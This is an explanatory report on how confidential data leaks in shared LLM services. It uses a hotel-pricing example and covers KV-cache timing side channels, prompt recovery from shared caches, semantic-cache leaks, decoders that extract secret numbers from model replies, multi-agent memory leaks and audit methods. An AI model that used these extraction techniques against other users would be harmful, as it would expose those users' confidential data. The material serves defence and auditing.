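Hotels A and B can have separate document stores and adapters but still share a cache on the server that runs the model. Differential privacy doesn't prevent leaks through this cache, because it protects training data, and the cache holds parts of requests that customers sent minutes or hours ago.

### Why providers reuse earlier results

For each token in a prompt, a model computes numbers called keys and values, which depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two prompts that begin identically therefore produce the same keys and values up to the first difference, so a server can store these numbers in a key-value (KV) cache instead of computing them again. For example, after processing "Suggest a rate for Zenith", a server can reuse most of the work for "Suggest a rate for Acme", but none of it for "Please suggest a rate for Acme", because the first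 word is different. Commercial services usually require a much longer match, often of 1,024 tokens.

In *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026), a server took 149.6 milliseconds to start answering a new prompt, but only 32.8 milliseconds when it had already stored the prompt's first 2,119 tokens. Providers pass on some of the savings from caching to customers. OpenAI charged 90% less for cached input on its GPT-5 models, according to *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026).

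Hotel B can notice the reuse because its answer starts sooner. On some servers, a matching request also moves ahead in the queue. Many providers charge less for cached input tokens and so report how many were used, but B would see that number only if the hotels' software vendor passed it on.

B can't tell from a match who sent the text, so with 200 hotels on the service, a match may be of little use. But if the text names a client that only A and B compete for, B knows that the text came from A.

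B's prompt also has to match A's word for word up to and including the secret. The vendor's software makes this easier by putting the same instructions at the start of every hotel's prompt. But if the software then adds the hotel's name, B's prompts stop matching A's there, and B can't test anything after it.

### Telling a match from noise

In a small test in *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs* (2026), the first word took 69 milliseconds to arrive when the server had stored the prompt and 120 milliseconds when it hadn't. With those times, B could treat anything faster than about 95 milliseconds as a match. However, network delays and other users' requests also affect the time. If this noise is typically 20 milliseconds, B will be wrong about 10% of the time. At 100 milliseconds, the error rate rises to 40%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

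Averaging *n* independent measurements divides the noise by √*n*, so 25 measurements with the larger noise are as good as one with the smaller. If *d* is the gap between the two average times divided by the typical noise, B needs about

(2.56 / *d*)²

measurements to be right 90% of the time. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured *d* on working servers. The last two columns below apply the formula to those measurements, assuming that the noise follows a bell curve.

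| Server | *d* | Wrong after one measurement | Measurements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One processor, normal traffic | 0.78 | 35% | about 11 |
| The same, with two simulated users added | 0.21 | 46% | about 150 |
| Two linked machines, no added load | 3.42 | 4% | 1 |
| The same, with added load | 0.51 | 40% | about 25 |

Adding more simulated users to the first server made no clear further difference. Abu Bakar doesn't consider a busy server a defence, because the load weakened the signal but did not remove it. Results vary a lot between systems. Without added load, a single measurement would be enough on the two linked machines but not on the first server.

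B can't simply repeat the test, because its first request puts the guessed text into the cache. A quick second answer may only show that B asked before. To get an independent measurement, B has to wait until the stored text expires and A sends it again.

The secret's position in the prompt also affects how easily B can detect a correct guess by timing. In Addagada's test, each reused token saved about 0.055 milliseconds, so matching another 16 tokens would save less than one millisecond. If the name of A's client appears at the very end of a long prompt, B will hardly be able to detect a correct guess. But if 2,000 tokens of standard contract terms follow the name, a correct guess lets the server reuse all of them, which saves more than 100 milliseconds.

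### Attacks in the laboratory

In *I Know What You Asked*, a paper at the NDSS security conference, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed that an ordinary user could recover other users' prompts from a shared cache. They ran SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, on a single processor with the open model Llama 2 13B. When several requests were waiting, SGLang first served the one that matched the most stored text. An attacker could therefore send several guesses and tell from the order of the replies which one was right, without measuring small differences in time.

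The attacker had to know how SGLang scheduled requests and how the model split text into tokens, both of which are often public. The attacker used a language model on their own computer to generate likely next tokens and recovered the prompt one token at a time.

| What the attacker knew | Prompts recovered fully or partly | Average share of the text recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the prompt | 95% | 81% |
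| The template, but not what the user entered | 99% | 99% |
| The user's entry and the answer, but not the template | 98% | 91% |

The success rates count partial recoveries, so they overstate how well the attack works. The attacker with no prior knowledge fully recovered only 56 of 180 fill-in-the-blank prompts from an online marketplace.

The second row is closest to the situation of our hotels, which use the same software and probably the same forms. In one example, the attacker knew the template of a fitness prompt and needed only 60 guesses, plus filler requests, to find the user's sex, age, weight and height. A corporate rate in a standard form is a similar target.

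The attack became less effective when more than about 200 simulated users shared the processor, because their requests pushed the target's text out of the cache sooner. Wu and colleagues did not test a public cloud service, where the attacker's request may go to a different machine from the target's. They reported the problem to SGLang's developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance. By the time of publication, ByteDance had acknowledged it and SGLang's developers were discussing changes.

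Most of the attacker's guesses go into a few hard words, such as names and technical terms, which are often the ones the attacker most wants. In *OptiLeak*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of guesses by training the guessing model on public text from the target's field, then training it further on the words it found hardest. On financial questions, the average number of requests per token fell from 241 to 19. With a limit of 1,000 requests, the share of prompts the attacker recovered rose from 2% to 90%.

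The improvement was smaller on medical questions, with two to three times fewer requests. It also depends on knowing the target's field. On one set of medical questions, a guesser trained on finance needed 54% more requests than an untrained one. Hotel B knows what business A is in, so it would not have this problem. But Wang and colleagues also used SGLang in a laboratory, so they showed that guessing can take few requests once the signal is clear, not that commercial services give such a clear signal.

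### Tests of live services

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024 for *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another sent a prompt whose first 95% was identical. The researchers compared the response times with those for new prompts, and counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests.

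Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers. Seven of them, including OpenAI and Microsoft Azure, shared a cache between all customers for at least one model. OpenAI did this for an embedding model, but shared the cache for its chat model GPT-4o mini only within an organisation, as its documentation said. The researchers told the providers in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation.

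On these services, an attacker could check whether someone had sent a particular long text, but Gu and colleagues failed to recover unknown text token by token. They couldn't reliably detect one extra matching token, and a single wrong token ruins every later guess. They thought it might be easier to recover private details that fill the blanks in a known template.

The providers' changes did not protect customers who reached the providers through an intermediary. Fahey tested three providers in November and December 2025, both directly and through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. OpenRouter normally sends its customers' requests through its own account with each provider, so the provider treats all those customers as one organisation.

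| Provider | Two customers with direct accounts | Two OpenRouter customers | Two OpenRouter customers using their own provider accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing detected | Reported reuse in 100% of tests | No sharing detected |
| Fireworks | No sharing detected | Clear difference in timing | No sharing detected |
| OpenAI | No sharing detected | Reported reuse in 4.8% of tests | No sharing detected |

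OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked for access to the code. Fahey granted it and heard nothing more.

In *KeyPooling* (August 2026), Sun, Cai and colleagues found that the problem was still common. They installed five open-source gateways, programs that pass many customers' requests on to model providers. None gave each customer a separate provider account by default. When two customers shared an account, all five gateways let one detect the other's text at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers also examined 28 of the most heavily used commercial models on OpenRouter and found cache reuse between customers for 12, which handled about a third of the 28 models' traffic. Only one model gave a clear negative result. Tests of 11 were inconclusive, and four were not tested.

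The attack relied mainly on the reported number of cached tokens, and the available timing data was little better than chance. On one live service that reported cached tokens one by one, the attack recovered a made-up secret of eight words, each chosen from four known options. Finding the secret among 65,536 possibilities (16 bits of information) took 258 requests, including the control tests.

Sun and colleagues stress that these conditions were favourable and that they found no live service where they could reliably extract arbitrary text. This is more reassuring for a customer worried about long confidential documents than for hotel A, whose corporate rate could be any of 128 whole-dollar amounts and so contains only 7 bits.

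### Caches that return whole answers

Some applications store answers and return them when someone asks the same question again, so the model doesn't have to run. A semantic cache also does this for similar questions. It converts each question into an embedding, searches for the closest earlier question, and returns that question's answer if the two are similar enough.

If hotels share such a cache, it can leak A's answer itself. Suppose A's manager asks, "What should we charge Acme for 40 rooms in November?" and the assistant replies that A's contract sets the rate at $163. If B's manager later asks nearly the same question, the cache may return A's answer. B doesn't have to measure anything or even intend to spy, and the model can't refuse because it never receives B's question.

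An attacker can also search a semantic cache deliberately, and each guess only has to be close to the original question. According to Addagada, an earlier study called InputSnatch extracted between 43% and 100% of the cached legal questions it targeted, depending on the area of law.

A stricter similarity threshold would reduce accidental leaks but can't eliminate them, because two competing hotels have good reason to ask the same question in the same words. The vendor has to store each hotel's answers separately, as it should with documents. It could still share answers to questions about public matters, such as the date of a convention, if the assistant wrote them without using any hotel's private data.

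### Separate caches and shared public openings

A separate prefix cache for each tenant closes the channel, because B's requests can then never reuse A's stored text. The server can do this by adding a different secret value for each tenant to the label of a prompt's first block. Each later label depends on the one before it, so this separates the whole prompt. vLLM, another widely used serving program, has a setting for this. The method doesn't work for semantic caches, which compare meanings, because a secret label doesn't change how similar two questions are.

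The cost of separate caches depends on how much text different customers have in common. Gu and colleagues expect separate caches to keep most of the benefit, since users rarely send the same long opening. That is reasonable for ordinary chats, but not for products that put thousands of tokens of instructions before every request. Sun and colleagues modelled such products using 5,713 requests from public chat logs and the standard instructions of five AI agents. Processing the input cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much with separate caches as with one shared cache. Hotels that ask a question only every few hours would lose the most, because their stored instructions would usually expire before the next question.

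The vendor can avoid most of that cost by sharing only the public opening of each prompt and keeping the rest separate for each customer. In the same model, this cost 1.7% to 2.5% more than sharing everything, and no customer could reuse another's private text. Addagada estimates that a prompt with 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones would keep about 93% of the time saved by full sharing. With 1,500 shared tokens, it would keep 63%.

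This closes the channel only if the shared part is public. Sun and colleagues recommend sharing only fixed templates the operator has registered in advance, and treating documents, memories and anything else the software inserts as private. The boundary between public and private text also has to fall at the end of a cache block, since a block that contains the last public words and the first private ones would reveal both.

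The alternative is to use software to detect which text is sensitive. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) describes one such system, SafeKV, which handled up to 2.66 times as much work as systems with stricter separation. According to Abu Bakar, it stopped more than 94% of attacks on average. However, a detector built to find card numbers and addresses might not flag "Acme, $163" as a secret.

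These costs come from models and experiments, so they may not match what a large provider would pay. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of systems for serving language models, notes that only one of the attack papers it reviewed included a test of its proposed defences on a shared system of commercial size.

Our pricing vendor may not be able to separate the caches itself, because the model provider runs them. OpenAI separates caches by organisation, and a customer can't create extra organisations without OpenAI's help. Anthropic separates them by workspace, a division within an organisation, but allows only 100 workspaces per organisation, which is too few for a vendor with 200 hotels to give each its own. On Amazon's and Google's platforms, Anthropic's caches are separated only by organisation.

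OpenAI lets customers add a label that influences which server handles a request. When Sun and colleagues gave each customer a different secret label, cache reuse between customers fell from three out of three trials to none. But OpenAI offers the label to make caching more efficient, not to control access. Fahey points out that requests with different labels can still reach the same server.

The vendor can instead put a different random code in each hotel's prompts, just after the public instructions. B's prompts then stop matching A's at the code, whichever provider runs the model. The code adds about 17 to 24 tokens and may distract the model. In Sun and colleagues' tests with local models, two versions of the code reduced correct answers from 100 out of 100 to 79 and 85. A small trial with a commercial model found no such loss.

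### Delays, larger blocks and expiry times

Random delays only slow the attacker, and they can add more time than the cache saves. In the earlier example, a match takes 69 milliseconds and a new prompt takes 120. If the server adds a random delay of up to 200 milliseconds, the average delay is 100 milliseconds, about twice what the cache saves. Yet about a quarter of matches would still arrive in under 120 milliseconds, which no new prompt could do, so one fast answer could reveal a match.

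Delaying every cache match until a new prompt would have been ready closes the timing channel. Customers lose the faster answers, but Gu and colleagues note that the provider still saves computing. The provider must also hide the number of cached tokens, any discount for them, and any change in the order of replies. Otherwise, B could still detect a match, for example from its bill.

Larger cache blocks make unknown text much harder to recover, because the attacker has to guess a whole block at once. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) proposed sharing only in units of several tokens, and vLLM now uses 16-token blocks by default. Addagada calculates that 16 unknown tokens have about 10⁸³ possible combinations. But if B knows the standard form and is missing only the rate, there may be just 128 possibilities, however large the block is.

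Shorter expiry times give B less time to test its guesses, but a server that deletes stored text after five minutes instead of an hour has to process more prompts from scratch. B can still succeed if it guesses soon enough, or if A sends the same text every day. Limits on the number of requests are also less effective when B has few guesses to test. Sun and colleagues estimate that recovering eight words from a list of 2,048 would take 98,370 requests with their method, which a provider could reasonably block. Testing 128 possible rates would take far fewer, and B could spread them over several days and accounts.

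## When one model holds several parties' data at once

Separate caches, adapters and document stores can't protect hotel A when the task requires the assistant to combine A's data with a rival's, so the model itself has to select what to withhold. For example, to divide a 400-room booking between hotels A and B on terms the conference organiser accepts, a shared assistant needs each hotel's free rooms and lowest acceptable price, and the organiser's budget. A team that shares an assistant also wants it to combine what the members know, and a vendor may want an assistant to learn from every hotel's conversations and store the lessons for all of them.

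### Recovering a number the model refuses to state

Fairoze and colleagues recovered secret numbers from commercial models' replies to harmless requests. They describe the attack as a game in which a model receives a context containing a secret. The attacker sends the model a fixed number of prompts, reads the replies, and answers one yes-or-no question about the secret. The replies leak information about the secret if reading them makes the attacker more likely to answer correctly.

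A few yes-or-no findings can pick out one value among many. The answers to *k* findings can form 2ᵏ patterns, so they can distinguish at most 2ᵏ values. Identifying a secret with *m* possible values therefore takes log₂ *m* findings, rounded up. Suppose A's corporate rate is $163, and B knows only that it is one of the 128 whole-dollar amounts from $100 to $227. B first finds that the rate is below $164, which leaves 64 amounts. It then finds that the rate is at least $132, which leaves 32, and five more findings leave only $163. That makes seven findings, or log₂ 128, and doubling the number of possible amounts would add one more.

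B won't be certain of any one finding. If each is right 95% of the time, all seven are right about 70% of the time, and B can raise that figure by reading more replies. For their tests with numbers, the researchers skipped the yes-or-no questions and used a small trained model, the decoder, to guess each digit directly.

The decoder works because a model that is protecting 63 tends to leave 63 out when someone asks it for random two-digit numbers. If the model picked numbers uniformly, any given number would be missing from a list of 1,000 only about four times in 100,000, so its absence would stand out. Real models pick some numbers more often than others, which is why the researchers needed a trained decoder. They also tested it with several other numbers of the same length in the context. The decoder did no better than chance on those, even where it recovered the protected one.

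Stronger secrecy instructions can therefore make the leak worse. The table shows the share of digits the decoder guessed correctly for two-digit secrets. Random guessing would get 10% right.

| Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long formal confidentiality policy | 64% | 62% | 68% |
| Ordinary instruction not to reveal the code | 43% | 42% | 70% |
| One line asking the model to keep it private | 5% | 17% | 69% |

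The researchers tested the decoder on just ten secrets and trained it only on replies given under the ordinary instruction, so some of the low figures may mean that it was trained to detect the wrong pattern. But Opus and GPT-5.4 also avoided the secret much less under the casual wordings, which fits the explanation. Protecting A's rate with a casual instruction would still be a mistake, since the model might then state it.

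Training a model to follow instructions better doesn't fix this either. Fairoze and colleagues ran the attack on an open model, OLMo 3 32B Think, at successive stages of its training. Before the model had learned to follow instructions, the decoder could narrow a two-digit secret to the equivalent of seven or eight equally likely candidates. After the last stage, it could narrow the secret to the equivalent of fewer than three.

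How much leaks depends heavily on the request. Lists of numbers of the right length leaked most, while stories and recipes revealed nothing detectable about two-digit secrets. An assistant that answers only questions about room bookings would therefore keep B from using the prompts that leak most, but it might not stop the leak completely. In a separate test with 178 real users' requests and a one-digit secret, the researchers deleted every digit from Opus's replies, and a decoder that compared the meaning of the remaining text still guessed the secret 61% of the time.

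Facts can leak this way too, though less reliably. The researchers gave Opus random selections from 15 facts about one fictional user and had it write routine messages, such as an explanation of the user's productivity at work. Given only a message, their classifier flagged 64% of the facts that had been in the context, but also 32% of those that hadn't. For example, it detected that the user had read two books on adoption, though the message never mentioned this. A single message is weak evidence, but B may receive hundreds from A's assistant.

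An attacker has to pay for training data only once per model, because the decoder trained on it can work against anyone who uses that model. For Opus, the data cost $134 for two-digit secrets and about $5,000 for the best attack on four-digit secrets. An attacker who can also insert instructions into a request can make some models encode a secret in a harmless-looking feature of the reply.

The researchers state the attack's limits. It needs a finite list of possible values, so they did not try it on secrets in free text. The attacker has to know which model wrote the replies, or do more work. The secret numbers were random, whereas real ones have structure that could make recovery easier or harder. The structure of hotel rates would probably make it easier, because B can rule out most three-digit numbers in advance. The researchers also did not test whether a service could weaken the attack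 by altering replies or making them all the same length.

### Why refusing is not enough

A reply is safe only if it would have been almost equally likely whatever the secret was. Refusing a question achieves this at best for that one reply. The model still has the secret in its context when it answers other questions, and those answers can depend on it.

Whether the assistant refuses to answer can also depend on the secret. Suppose the organiser asks whether A would accept $150, and the assistant says no when the price is too low but declines to comment when A would accept it. The organiser will soon learn that declining to comment means yes. *GateMem* (2026), a test of assistants with shared memories, includes a similar failure. A patient's relative asked whether a chart was for dermatology or for a sexually transmitted infection, and one system marked its reply as redacted but still revealed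 which it was.

The more replies B can collect, the closer each reply must be to independent of the secret. In Sun and Xiao's bound on B's guesses, *T* measures how much B's observations can depend on the secret. For *n* independent replies, *T* can be up to *n* times as large as for one. If *T* is 0.001 for each reply, it is at most 0.1 for 100 replies, which still limits B to a 19% chance of picking the right one of ten equally likely candidates. If *T* is 0.01 for each reply, the bound on *T* after 100 replies is 1, which no longer limits B's chance of guessing correctly.

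When a secret is one of a short, known list of possible values, Fairoze and colleagues suggest training the model to produce the protected value as often as each of the others. Nobody knows how to do this for free text, because the possible values can't all be listed.

A mediator between two hotels and an organiser would be useless if its replies didn't depend on their secrets. If it reports that a deal with hotel A is possible, everyone learns that A's lowest price is within the organiser's budget. The realistic aim is for the replies to reveal nothing more about A's lowest price than the result the parties agreed to share does.

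### Teams and group chats

Most tests of whether models leak one person's information to another count only what the model states or clearly implies. They miss hidden patterns that a decoder can find, so the leak rates they report are minimums.

*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) presents 562 simulated workplace chats among teams of 20. An assistant speaks for one employee and has notes about that person, including private matters such as an illness or immigration status. A colleague then asks a practical question, for example about scheduling. A good answer respects the employee's limits without revealing the private reason for them.

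Models leaked private information more often to a group than to one person. On a subset of the chats, the researchers told the assistant which colleagues should not learn the information. GPT-5.5 revealed it in 27% of group replies, compared with 14% of replies to one colleague. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 23% and 10%. The next table covers the full set of chats, without that warning.

| Defence | GPT-5.5, leaks | GPT-5.5, useful answers | Gemini 2.5 Pro, leaks | Gemini 2.5 Pro, useful answers |
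|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 82% | 39% | 75% |
| Strictest privacy instruction | 9% | 66% | 9% | 66% |
| Instruction to check privacy step by step | 13% | 72% | 18% | 74% |

Instructions clearly reduce plain disclosure, so a vendor should use them despite the effect they can have on hidden leaks. They are much less effective with small models. Five open models with 4 to 14 billion weights still leaked in 51% to 58% of chats under the strictest instruction. A company that runs a small model on its own computers to keep data away from an AI provider may leak more of that data between colleagues.

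Ruzzetti and colleagues also asked the models separately who was in the chat, who already knew the secret, and whether sharing it was appropriate. The weaker models often lost track of the people. The strongest mostly either misjudged what was appropriate for the group as a whole or answered every question correctly and leaked the secret anyway, which better judgement alone would not have prevented.

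In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 265 tasks for teams that share one system of agents. They labelled every fact by whether the task needed it and which members could see it. When a single agent had access to everything, Claude Fable 5.1 included 40% of the inappropriate facts at least once across three runs in the information it gathered, and GPT-6 Astra included 19%. Giving each member a separate agent, which had to ask the others for information, reduced these shares to 11% and 12%. But it also reduced the share of needed facts that Fable found from 99% to 68%.

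Across all the models and arrangements, 80% to 100% of runs failed. This rate doesn't measure leaks alone, because a run also failed if the system missed one needed fact, and the researchers counted every single-agent run as a failure because all the members shared the agent. The results for different kinds of facts are more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol revealed only 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task, but 36% of private details attached to facts it needed, such as the medical appointment that made someone unavailable at ten o'clock. It revealed 43% of facts that seemed relevant but should not have affected the decision. A's lowest acceptable price is highly relevant to a booking negotiation, so it is the kind of secret that models handle worst.

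Gupta and colleagues also tested a model trained specifically for privacy, which included 76% of inappropriate facts, compared with 25% for Sol. It had only four billion weights, so this shows little about what the same training would do for a large model. Two separate checks on Sol's output each cut the inappropriate facts to 6%, but the share of needed facts that got through fell from 97% to between 75% and 78%.

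Such a check has to cover messages between agents and any shared memory, as well as the final answer. In *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), messages between agents leaked private data in 69% of cases, and final outputs did in 27%. When Gupta and colleagues gave Sol's agents a shared memory as well as private ones, the agents sent fewer messages and leaked less in them. But the share of restricted facts that reached the wrong members rose from 15–28%, depending on the privacy instruction, to 36–50%.

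### Lessons stored for everyone

A vendor could have its assistant record lessons from each job and use them for every hotel. In *Who Remembers What?*, Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026) tested MixUA, a system that does this for programming and office tasks. They paired five fictional users with seven AI agents. Each pair worked through its tasks over three rounds, and MixUA added lessons to its memory after each round.

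Each lesson goes into one of four stores, which are open to everyone, to one user working with any agent, to one agent working with any user, or to one user working with one agent. A lesson may be shared only where it is both valid and safe to disclose. For example, a fix for a software bug can go to everyone, while a user's preferred date format stays with that user.

Before anything enters these stores, a model splits the record of each job into a reusable part and a protected part. Two isolated writers each turn one part into lessons, and the writer that reads the protected part can save only to the user's own stores. The software, rather than the writers, assigns each lesson's privacy label according to the part it came from. A writer's mistake therefore can't publish protected material, but such material can still be published if the splitting model wrongly puts it in the reusable part.

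To measure leaks, the researchers gave each user nine personal details, such as an address and a social security number, and 14 other facts, such as a medical condition or recent web searches. Each user's views on which of the 14 were private came from a real person's survey answers, so the same kind of fact could be private for one user and not for another. Before each job, the researchers hid some of the facts in ordinary-looking files in the agent's working folder, for instance a half-completed loan application called "form.txt".

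They counted how often an agent opened one of these files, which they call exposure. To measure leakage, they searched for exact copies of each planted fact in the material going to the writers, the stores, and the memory that other users received. They also had a model check a fifth of the cases for paraphrases.

In the third round, agents completed 72% of tasks without any memory and 78% when each pair of user and agent had only its own memory. They completed about 86% when everyone shared one memory store, and between 86% and 90% with the four versions of MixUA. The MixUA agents opened a planted file in 11% to 26% of jobs. Three of the versions never put a private fact where it didn't belong in about 18,000 checks each, and the fourth did so four times. In one job, an agent working on a programming puzzle opened a passport form and copied the holder's name, birth date and address into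 its record. The splitting step removed all of these details and kept the lesson about the puzzle.

These are good results, but they don't show how much private information would have leaked without the check. The single store for everyone used the same splitting step and didn't leak any planted facts either. The researchers do have a comparison for users' preferences. Under MixUA, 0.9% to 4.8% of checks found one user's preference in another user's memory. When a shared store also received the protected material, the figure was 5.5% for the store open to everyone and 26.3% for stores shared by each agent's users. The average cost per task rose from $0.30 without memory to between $1.22 and $3.43 with MixUA, not counting the splitting step.

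The test also covered accidental leaks, not attacks, and the private facts had nothing to do with the tasks. A hotel's secrets are harder to separate from the assistant's work. If the assistant learns that a large employer accepts $163 on slow Tuesdays, that is both a useful lesson about pricing and what A wants to hide. Removing A's name wouldn't help if B knows where the employer's staff stay. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their system, which has no store for a team's secrets. They also warn that their low leak rates don't justify using shared memory without access control and privacy review.

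### Labels that follow the data

In *AIM* (2026), another shared memory system, a model labels each memory private or public when the system stores it. Later searches leave out other users' private memories. If the label is right, the protection doesn't depend on how the answering model behaves. But if the labelling model marks A's rate as public, every later search will treat it as public.

More specific labels can prevent more leaks. Wang and colleagues tested cases in which a user asked one agent to keep work details to itself. The details reached the memory for the user's personal tasks with other agents in 95% of cases without a separate store for that user and agent, and in 22% with one. Even 22% would be far too high for a consultant who prices rooms for two competing hotels.

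Stricter retrieval often loses useful answers. *GateMem* compared ordinary retrieval with retrieval that also considers who is asking and what they may see. With GPT-5.4 in simulated hospitals, the stricter version cut the failure rate on requests that called for a refusal or a redacted answer from 25% to 11%, but the share of legitimate requests answered completely fell from 65% to 37%. In simulated offices, failures fell from 30% to 20% with no loss of useful answers, so the loss depends a lot on the setting.

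Anything the software makes from labeled data must also carry that data's label. A summary of A's contract needs A's label, and a note based on both hotels' figures should go only to people who may see both. Applied strictly, this rule would prevent every hotel from seeing a lesson drawn from 200 hotels. The vendor therefore needs a rule for removing labels, such as removing them from a lesson only when several owners' conversations independently support it.

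Deletion has to reach every place the data has gone. When *GateMem* gave GPT-5.4 the full history, including users' requests to forget something, the model failed to treat the information as forgotten in 2% to 11% of tests, depending on the setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed in up to 65%, so Hotel A can't rely on a model to ignore old plans that are still in its context.

### Keeping the secret away from the model

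The surest defence is to give the model only the information the task needs. A scheduling assistant needs to know that someone is busy at ten, but not why. Gupta and colleagues found that supplying facts this way, each with a privacy note, substantially reduced leaks. They call this an idealised condition, because someone has to know in advance what each task will need.

Keeping private data out of the model is easier when the negotiation is over one number. An ordinary program could hold A's lowest price and tell the model only whether an offer is acceptable, while the model writes the messages. No prompt or decoder could then extract more from the model than the program's answers reveal. But those answers are always correct, so anyone who can test offers freely needs only seven to find A's lowest price among 128 possible prices. The vendor can prevent this by making every offer binding.

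The way the program sets the final price also affects how much the organiser learns about A. If the program splits the difference between the organiser's limit and A's lowest price, an organiser with a limit of $170 who gets a price of $165 can work out that A would have taken $160. If the organiser instead pays what it offered, it learns only that A's lowest price was no higher than that.

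## How to test whether a safeguard holds

Hotel A can't inspect the vendor's search filters, caches or training data, so it usually has only the vendor's word that its secrets are safe. Better evidence comes from changing A's data and checking whether anything hotel B can observe changes too.

### Canaries in one account, searches from another

The simplest test uses two accounts that the vendor believes belong to unrelated hotels. The tester puts canaries into the first account and tries to get them out through the second. Each canary goes into only one place, such as a contract, a chat or a saved memory, so if it turns up in the second account, the tester knows where it came from.

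A random code is easy to search for, but a model may leave it out when summarising a contract. *ContextLeak* (2025), which tests data supplied at runtime, also uses rare words and false statements as canaries, such as that the sun rises from the west. A false statement can survive paraphrasing. For example, if A's contract lets Acme's staff bring their horses and B's assistant mentions Acme's horses, the tester has found a leak without having to match the exact wording.

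Leaked text may also be disguised. The tests in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) remove spaces and punctuation from each answer before searching for a 16-character secret. They also decode base64, a common way to write data as letters and digits.

The tester has to try every way of reaching the data. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, a live service that stores memories for AI agents. Some of the researchers work on MemClaw. Within one customer's account, they created four groups of six agents and had one agent in each group store two secrets. All 24 agents then searched for all eight secrets. Of the 164 searches that should have returned nothing, 72 returned the secret.

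Agents could also fetch a memory by its ID number. For these requests, the service checked only which customer the agent belonged to, so an agent could read another group's memories without permission. The company fixed this the next day, and 36 repeat attempts failed. The barrier between customers held throughout, but a pricing vendor that kept all its hotels in one account would have depended on the barrier between groups, which had failed.

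In another test of the same service, agents searched 80 times for facts stored by other groups and found none. A vendor that had run only this test would have thought the search was safe.

The tester also has to confirm that the rightful owner can find each canary, because a broken search returns nothing to anyone. In the first MemClaw test, 4 of the 28 searches that should have succeeded found nothing.

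Testing the weights takes longer because the vendor first has to train a model on the canaries. The vendor also leaves similar canaries out of training, to show how probable such text would be anyway. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) added 3,000 canaries to the Enron emails, held back another 3,000, and measured how much fine-tuning raised the probability of each. Odd but readable text written by a language model generally gave a stronger signal than strings of random tokens, so a tester who used only random strings could underestimate the leak.

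### Running the system with and without A's data

A search for canaries won't detect advice that reflects A's bookings without mentioning them. To detect such advice, the tester needs two copies of the system that differ only in A's data. A is nearly full on Friday in one copy and half empty in the other. The tester asks both copies B's questions and compares the answers.

Everything else has to match, including the model version, the other hotels' data, the public prices and the cache contents. If the tester can make both copies use the same random numbers, a single different answer shows that A's data had an effect. Otherwise the tester has to compare many answers. If B's recommended price typically varies by $10 from run to run, and A's data shifts the average by $2, the tester needs about 400 runs of each copy for an 80% chance of detecting the shift.

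The tester can train a classifier to guess which copy produced each written answer. If the classifier is right 55% of the time on a large set of new answers, A's data affected them even if none mentions A. In Sun and Xiao's bound on what B can guess, *T* would be at least 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.1. *T* could be higher, because a better classifier might find more differences.

Comparing two copies also helps the tester avoid mistaking coincidence for leakage. In *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (2026), a simple count of short phrases shared between one agent's private reasoning and another agent's text indicated 84% leakage. Most of the overlap arose because both agents were solving the same problem and used the same formulas and terms. Ignoring phrases already in the prompt or in earlier public messages helped only a little. The method still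 indicated 54% leakage when the private reasoning was hidden from the other agent, and 64% when it was not.

Artificial data can also leak private information without quoting it. Mitchell and colleagues had their fine-tuned model write 100,000 emails, then trained a second model on those emails alone. The second model still gave a higher probability to the canaries in the first model's training data than to canaries that had been held back. A vendor that replaces customers' documents with artificial ones therefore can't show that the replacements are safe just by searching them for copied text.

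The acceptable difference depends on the safeguard. Under RealPage's runtime rule, changing a rival's private data should not change a landlord's recommended rent at all. In an average of fifty hotels, A's data is supposed to have some effect, so the tester has to measure how large it is.

### What 300 clean probes show

*Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) tested document search with three fictitious customers. Each version of the system received 300 requests from one customer's account for another customer's documents. Without an access filter, 98% to 100% of the requests returned something they shouldn't have. With the filter, none did. The unfiltered results show that the requests could find a leak if there was one.

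If each request has a probability *p* of causing a leak, the chance of seeing no leak in *n* independent requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest leak rate that the test can't rule out at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| Probes without a leak | Highest rate not ruled out | Leaks in a million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 8% | 80,000 |
| 90 | 3.3% | 33,000 |
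| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

Even if 300 probes find no leaks, the filter could still leak as many as 10,000 times in a million requests. If the tester has also read the code and confirmed that every search passes through the filter, the true rate is probably much lower, but that confidence comes from reading the code, not from the probes.

The formula also assumes that the probes are independent. If the tester writes 30 questions in ten wordings each, and all ten wordings of a question succeed or fail together, the 300 probes count as only 30 and the limit rises from 1% to 9.5%. Some faults appear only under conditions that a low-traffic test never creates, like the cancelled requests that mixed up ChatGPT users' data in 2023.

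The result also covers only the kinds of request the tester sent. By this formula, the 160 failed direct requests in Fairoze and colleagues' tests imply that such requests succeed at most about 2% of the time, but the researchers' indirect attack worked far more often on some of the same models.

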